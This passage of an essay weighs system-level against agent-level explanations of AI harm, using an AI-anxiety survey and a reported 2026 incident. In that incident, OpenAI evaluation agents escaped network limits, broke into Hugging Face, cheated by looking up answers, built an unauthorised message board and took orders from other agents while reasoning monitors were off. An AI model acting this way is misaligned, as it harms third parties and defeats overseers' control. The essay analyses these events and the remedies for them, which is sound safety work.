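- About the system: who can stop a running agent when an alarm goes off, and how soon must they do it?
- About the agent: when this model gets a task that it can't finish, how often does it stop and report the problem, and how often does it go beyond what its instructions allow?

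The answer to the question about the system is a name and a time limit, which an inspector can check by setting off the alarm at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The answer to the question about the agent is a pair of rates, which testers can estimate by giving the model hundreds of impossible tasks under different conditions. A company might do well on one and badly on the other, for example by having excellent alarm drills but a model that breaks its limits every week, or a model that almost never breaks them but nobody to stop it when it does.

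Both questions lead to decisions. If the alarm goes unanswered, the company can change its rota. If the model breaks its limits too often, the company can retrain it, restrict it or not release it. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that a useful worry should lead to a decision, but it doesn't follow that the worry has to be about people. The original worry was unfocused because it was vague, and asking about the agent can also make it precise.

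### A survey of 1,151 adults

One way to test the claim would be to find out whether people with sociotechnical blindness are more afraid of AI. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025) appears at first to do this. Between July and October 2024, Uğur and Dursun surveyed 1,151 adults in one country, recruiting them through mailing lists, social media and printed questionnaires in schools and community settings. Respondents rated 63 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements measured nine things, including general anxiety about AI, fear of losing jobs to it, fear of a machine revolt, and what the study called "sociotechnical blindness".

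General anxiety averaged 3.70, and fear of a machine revolt averaged 3.03, almost exactly the midpoint. Age, gender, marital status, employment and use of AI together accounted for 8.3 percent of the variation in general anxiety. Five attitude measures accounted for another 42.9 percent, and sociotechnical blindness was the strongest of them (standardised coefficient 0.36), just ahead of fear of surveillance and misuse (0.35). People who felt competent with technology tended to be less anxious. But people who used AI were slightly more anxious on average than people who didn't (3.82 against 3.60), so familiarity with AI doesn't reliably remove the fear.

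The survey doesn't test Johnson and Verdicchio's claim, because it measures something different from what they call sociotechnical blindness. Johnson and Verdicchio use the term for people who fail to notice the humans in the system. In the survey, a typical statement for it is "People often overlook the societal consequences of AI." Somebody who agrees with this thinks that other people are blind, and may see the social side of AI very clearly, which is nearly the opposite of what Johnson and Verdicchio mean. The survey therefore found that people who think society neglects the consequences of AI are more anxious about it.

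Other studies also use the label for something other than a failure to notice the people who build and run AI. They use the questionnaire by Wang and Wang from which Uğur and Dursun adapted the statements. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* illustrates the same part of that questionnaire with a statement about fearing that AI will make us dependent. *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, a study of nursing students, describes it as measuring an inability to understand AI's inner workings, and *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism* describes it as measuring perceived risks.

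Even with better questions, a cross-sectional survey like this one, in which everyone answers once at about the same time, couldn't show what causes what. Believing that society neglects the risks may make people anxious, or anxious people may be quicker to notice neglect. Something else may also cause both, such as reading that an algorithm refused a neighbour a loan. Uğur and Dursun say that their design limits causal conclusions.

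Some of the published figures also conflict. Uğur and Dursun found that willingness to learn about AI went with more anxiety when considered alone (a correlation of 0.609), but with less anxiety once they accounted for the other measures (a coefficient of −0.17). They explain the reversal by overlap between the measures. The variance inflation factor measures how far one predictor overlaps with the others, and it equals 1 when there is no overlap. Given their other results, a reversal that large requires a factor of at least 5, but they report none above 1.25. At least one of the numbers must be wrong, so the exact coefficients deserve some caution.

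An experiment would be a better test. Researchers could write two reports of the heatwave night that give the same facts in different words. In one report, the robots leave a man waiting. In the other, the home leaves him waiting by giving one nurse ten robots to answer. A thousand readers would each get one report at random and then say how worried they were, what should change, and who could change it. If Johnson and Verdicchio are right, readers of the robot version should be at least as worried but less likely to mention the night shift. If both groups mentioned it equally often, the wording would be harmless, at least in a short report that includes all the facts.

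### The Hugging Face intrusion

A much more serious case emerged in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran many agents at once, each a copy of a model working on its own task, and tried to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around these restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents running on an internal research model did most of this, though agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part.

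METR, a research institute that evaluates AI models, found that there were many more agents than people had assumed. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, and that about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

OpenAI published several causes. Most of the facts about what the agents did have a counterpart in how people had set things up:

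| | In the system | In the agents' conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the agents had no safe way out | The agents rarely gave up, and some tried riskier and riskier methods |
| Cheating | Training had reinforced some complicated forms of cheating | Agents searched for the answers online and in other companies' systems |
| Communication | Training had taught some agents to work together | Agents with separate tasks set up a message board and pooled what they found |
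| Oversight | Monitors that read the models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests | Agents took on goals from other agents without checking who had approved them |

The unsolved tasks seem to have mattered a great deal. They made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the intrusion.

Training is hard to assign to either kind of design. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report, OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. People made that decision, but its result is now part of the model. Even if OpenAI trained its next model differently, this one would be just as persistent, which is presumably one reason the company quarantined it.

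People also had several chances to intervene. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI says that if its current monitoring of the models' reasoning had been running, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

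Most of these facts come from OpenAI, the company at fault, which could benefit from either account of the incident. Blaming the agents implies that nobody at OpenAI ordered an attack, while blaming missing safeguards implies that the products OpenAI sells with those safeguards are safer than the incident suggests. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) provided some outside scrutiny in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but they spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, which is not long for an incident with 70,000 messages. They say that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

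### A repair that lasted a few days

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had repaired the system once. By July 4, the agents had overloaded an internal service for installing software, and it broke down. The security team treated this as a security problem. It closed a known loophole, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also happened to wipe the message board. The evaluations then resumed. By July 8, OpenAI reports, the agents had found another way to leave each other messages and had got back onto the internet.

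This is the episode's best evidence against looking only at the system. The repair was sensible and would probably have been enough if the problem had been one loophole. But the agents still tended to look for help outside their tasks, so they found another route. The people who led the response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May. Someone who knew what the agents were doing might have kept the evaluation switched off.

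A defender of Johnson and Verdicchio could answer that the failure to pass on the news from May was a failure of the system. That's true, and OpenAI has since changed its rules on who must hear about such things. But the colleagues needed to pass on a fact about the agents, and a system can respond to a machine's dispositions only if somebody in it has examined them.

A disposition is what something tends to do in given circumstances. Glass has a disposition to break when dropped, but it doesn't want to break. So a person can accept everything Johnson and Verdicchio say about autonomy, deny that any machine has a will of its own, and still worry about what a model will do with an impossible task. The intrusion illustrates this. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the answer they were supposed to find, but they went on attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the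 test would also check how they found it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the continued attack gained them nothing. Their behaviour looks more like a determined pursuit of a score, based on a mistake about the scoring, than a bid for freedom.

An agent's dispositions do depend on its circumstances, including the system around it. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. This is strong support for designing the whole system carefully. But the rate may not always fall that much, and even a small rate matters when there are many agents. If half of 1,200 agents would have attacked without the safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would still leave six that attack.

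Agents also behaved differently within the same arrangement. Some read the message board, called what they saw unethical and took no further part. One had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, but carried on after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. An investigator who looked only at OpenAI's staffing and software would miss this difference, which is a useful clue about what to change. OpenAI now says it is training models to distrust instructions that don't come from someone with authority.

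### The knife and the robot

The agents' behaviour is uncomfortably close to that of Omohundro's chess robot, and it didn't begin with hacking. CyberScoop traces the message board back to May 8, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it couldn't reach. It tried to get them through the internal software service, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent, which was missing a database of protein sequences, left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Nobody had given these agents internet access or a way to talk to one another, but by the end of the month some had both.

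People made it possible for the agents to do harm by letting them write and run code, and by connecting the software service to the internet so that it could download packages. People can also restrict that access. But the access doesn't explain why so many agents looked for harmful options when all they had to do was fill in a spreadsheet or pass a test.

The Roomba is a poor example here because it can make only a few kinds of movement, which anyone who inspects it can list, whereas no such list exists for a model that writes its own programs. An agent still can't do anything without a command somewhere in its software, but with such a model, knowing this doesn't help anyone predict what the commands will be.

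The agents that broke into Hugging Face only partly resemble Omohundro's chess robot. They were working on hacking tasks, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards to find out what they could do. OpenAI lists cheating, persistence, unauthorised communication and borrowed goals among the patterns behind the incident, but it doesn't list a drive for self-protection, the part of the chess story that Johnson and Verdicchio objected to most.

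### Where the concern went

If the four-step mechanism were very strong, talk of agents attacking a company should have left people frightened and with nobody to turn to. Some of the coverage put the machines first, including the Washington Examiner's headline about 700 agents. But the Axios headline, a day earlier, was about warning signs that OpenAI had seen. State attorneys general also evidently knew to turn to the people behind the machines. According to CyberScoop, 15 of them wrote to OpenAI that month to demand more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

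This is only one incident, though, and an easy case because a well-known company was at the centre of it. The humans would be harder to find if the agents had run on a freely available model, on rented computers, for a customer who had given a false name. The mechanism may also do more harm before an incident, when there is no victim and no investigation to correct the first impression, than after one.

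OpenAI's own language sometimes invites the confusion. The company warns that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Nobody directed the attack, but people chose the tasks, the training and the reduced safeguards, and a reader could easily overlook those choices. OpenAI also predicts that many other models "will soon reach comparable capabilities", which makes this sound like something that will happen on its own, though each of those models will exist only if a company decides to train it.

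The forecast is still partly right. OpenAI can decide what it will train but not what its competitors will, and no single decision by anyone would remove the danger. Similarly, no driver could clear a large city's smog by staying at home. A resident can worry about the smog without believing that cars have wills of their own, and she needs a remedy that applies to every driver, such as an emissions limit. Johnson and Verdicchio's advice to follow the humans will sometimes lead to several thousand people, and concern should then focus on a rule or an agreement that covers them all.

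OpenAI's response shows how a finding about agents can lead to decisions by people. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested how smaller models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. For the most serious alarms, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a norm for people, much like the 30-minute limit for Annie's nurse. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models that recognise a broken task and stop. Somebody who cared only about people's decisions might have thought of the pause and the 30-minute rule, but would have had little reason to think of changing the training.

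### Telling the two kinds of cause apart

Investigators need the right records to tell whether a harm came mainly from the system or from an agent's dispositions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends looking at which tools an agent had and at the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. In one of its examples, an agent with remote access to a man's computer made changes he hadn't intended and left the machine unusable. Investigators can check the settings to see what access the system gave the agent. To judge the agent's conduct, they also need to know whether it noticed that its changes were risky. Its written reasoning may help, though a model's account of its reasons isn't always accurate.

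METR wants investigators to ask both kinds of question. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants them to establish which safeguards were active and under what conditions the incident happened. It also wants them to find out whether an agent tried to deceive people or would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

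Records of a single incident can't show what would have happened in other circumstances, so somebody has to rerun the situation and change one thing at a time. OpenAI did this by keeping the model and adding the safeguards from ChatGPT. The matching test would keep the July arrangement, with its impossible tasks and reduced safeguards, but use a model that had learned to stop when a task was broken. It would run in a copy of the network that was not connected to any real systems.

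Suppose, as an invented example, that the original model broke its limits in 200 out of 1,000 runs without the safeguards and in 2 with them. If the retrained model broke its limits in only 4 runs without the safeguards, either remedy would work well alone. The company would then have to ask which was more likely, that a member of staff would forget to switch the safeguards on or that the model would meet a new kind of task its training hadn't prepared it for. If the retrained model still broke its limits in 150 runs without the safeguards, the company would have to rely almost entirely on them, and staff should check that they were on before starting any evaluation.
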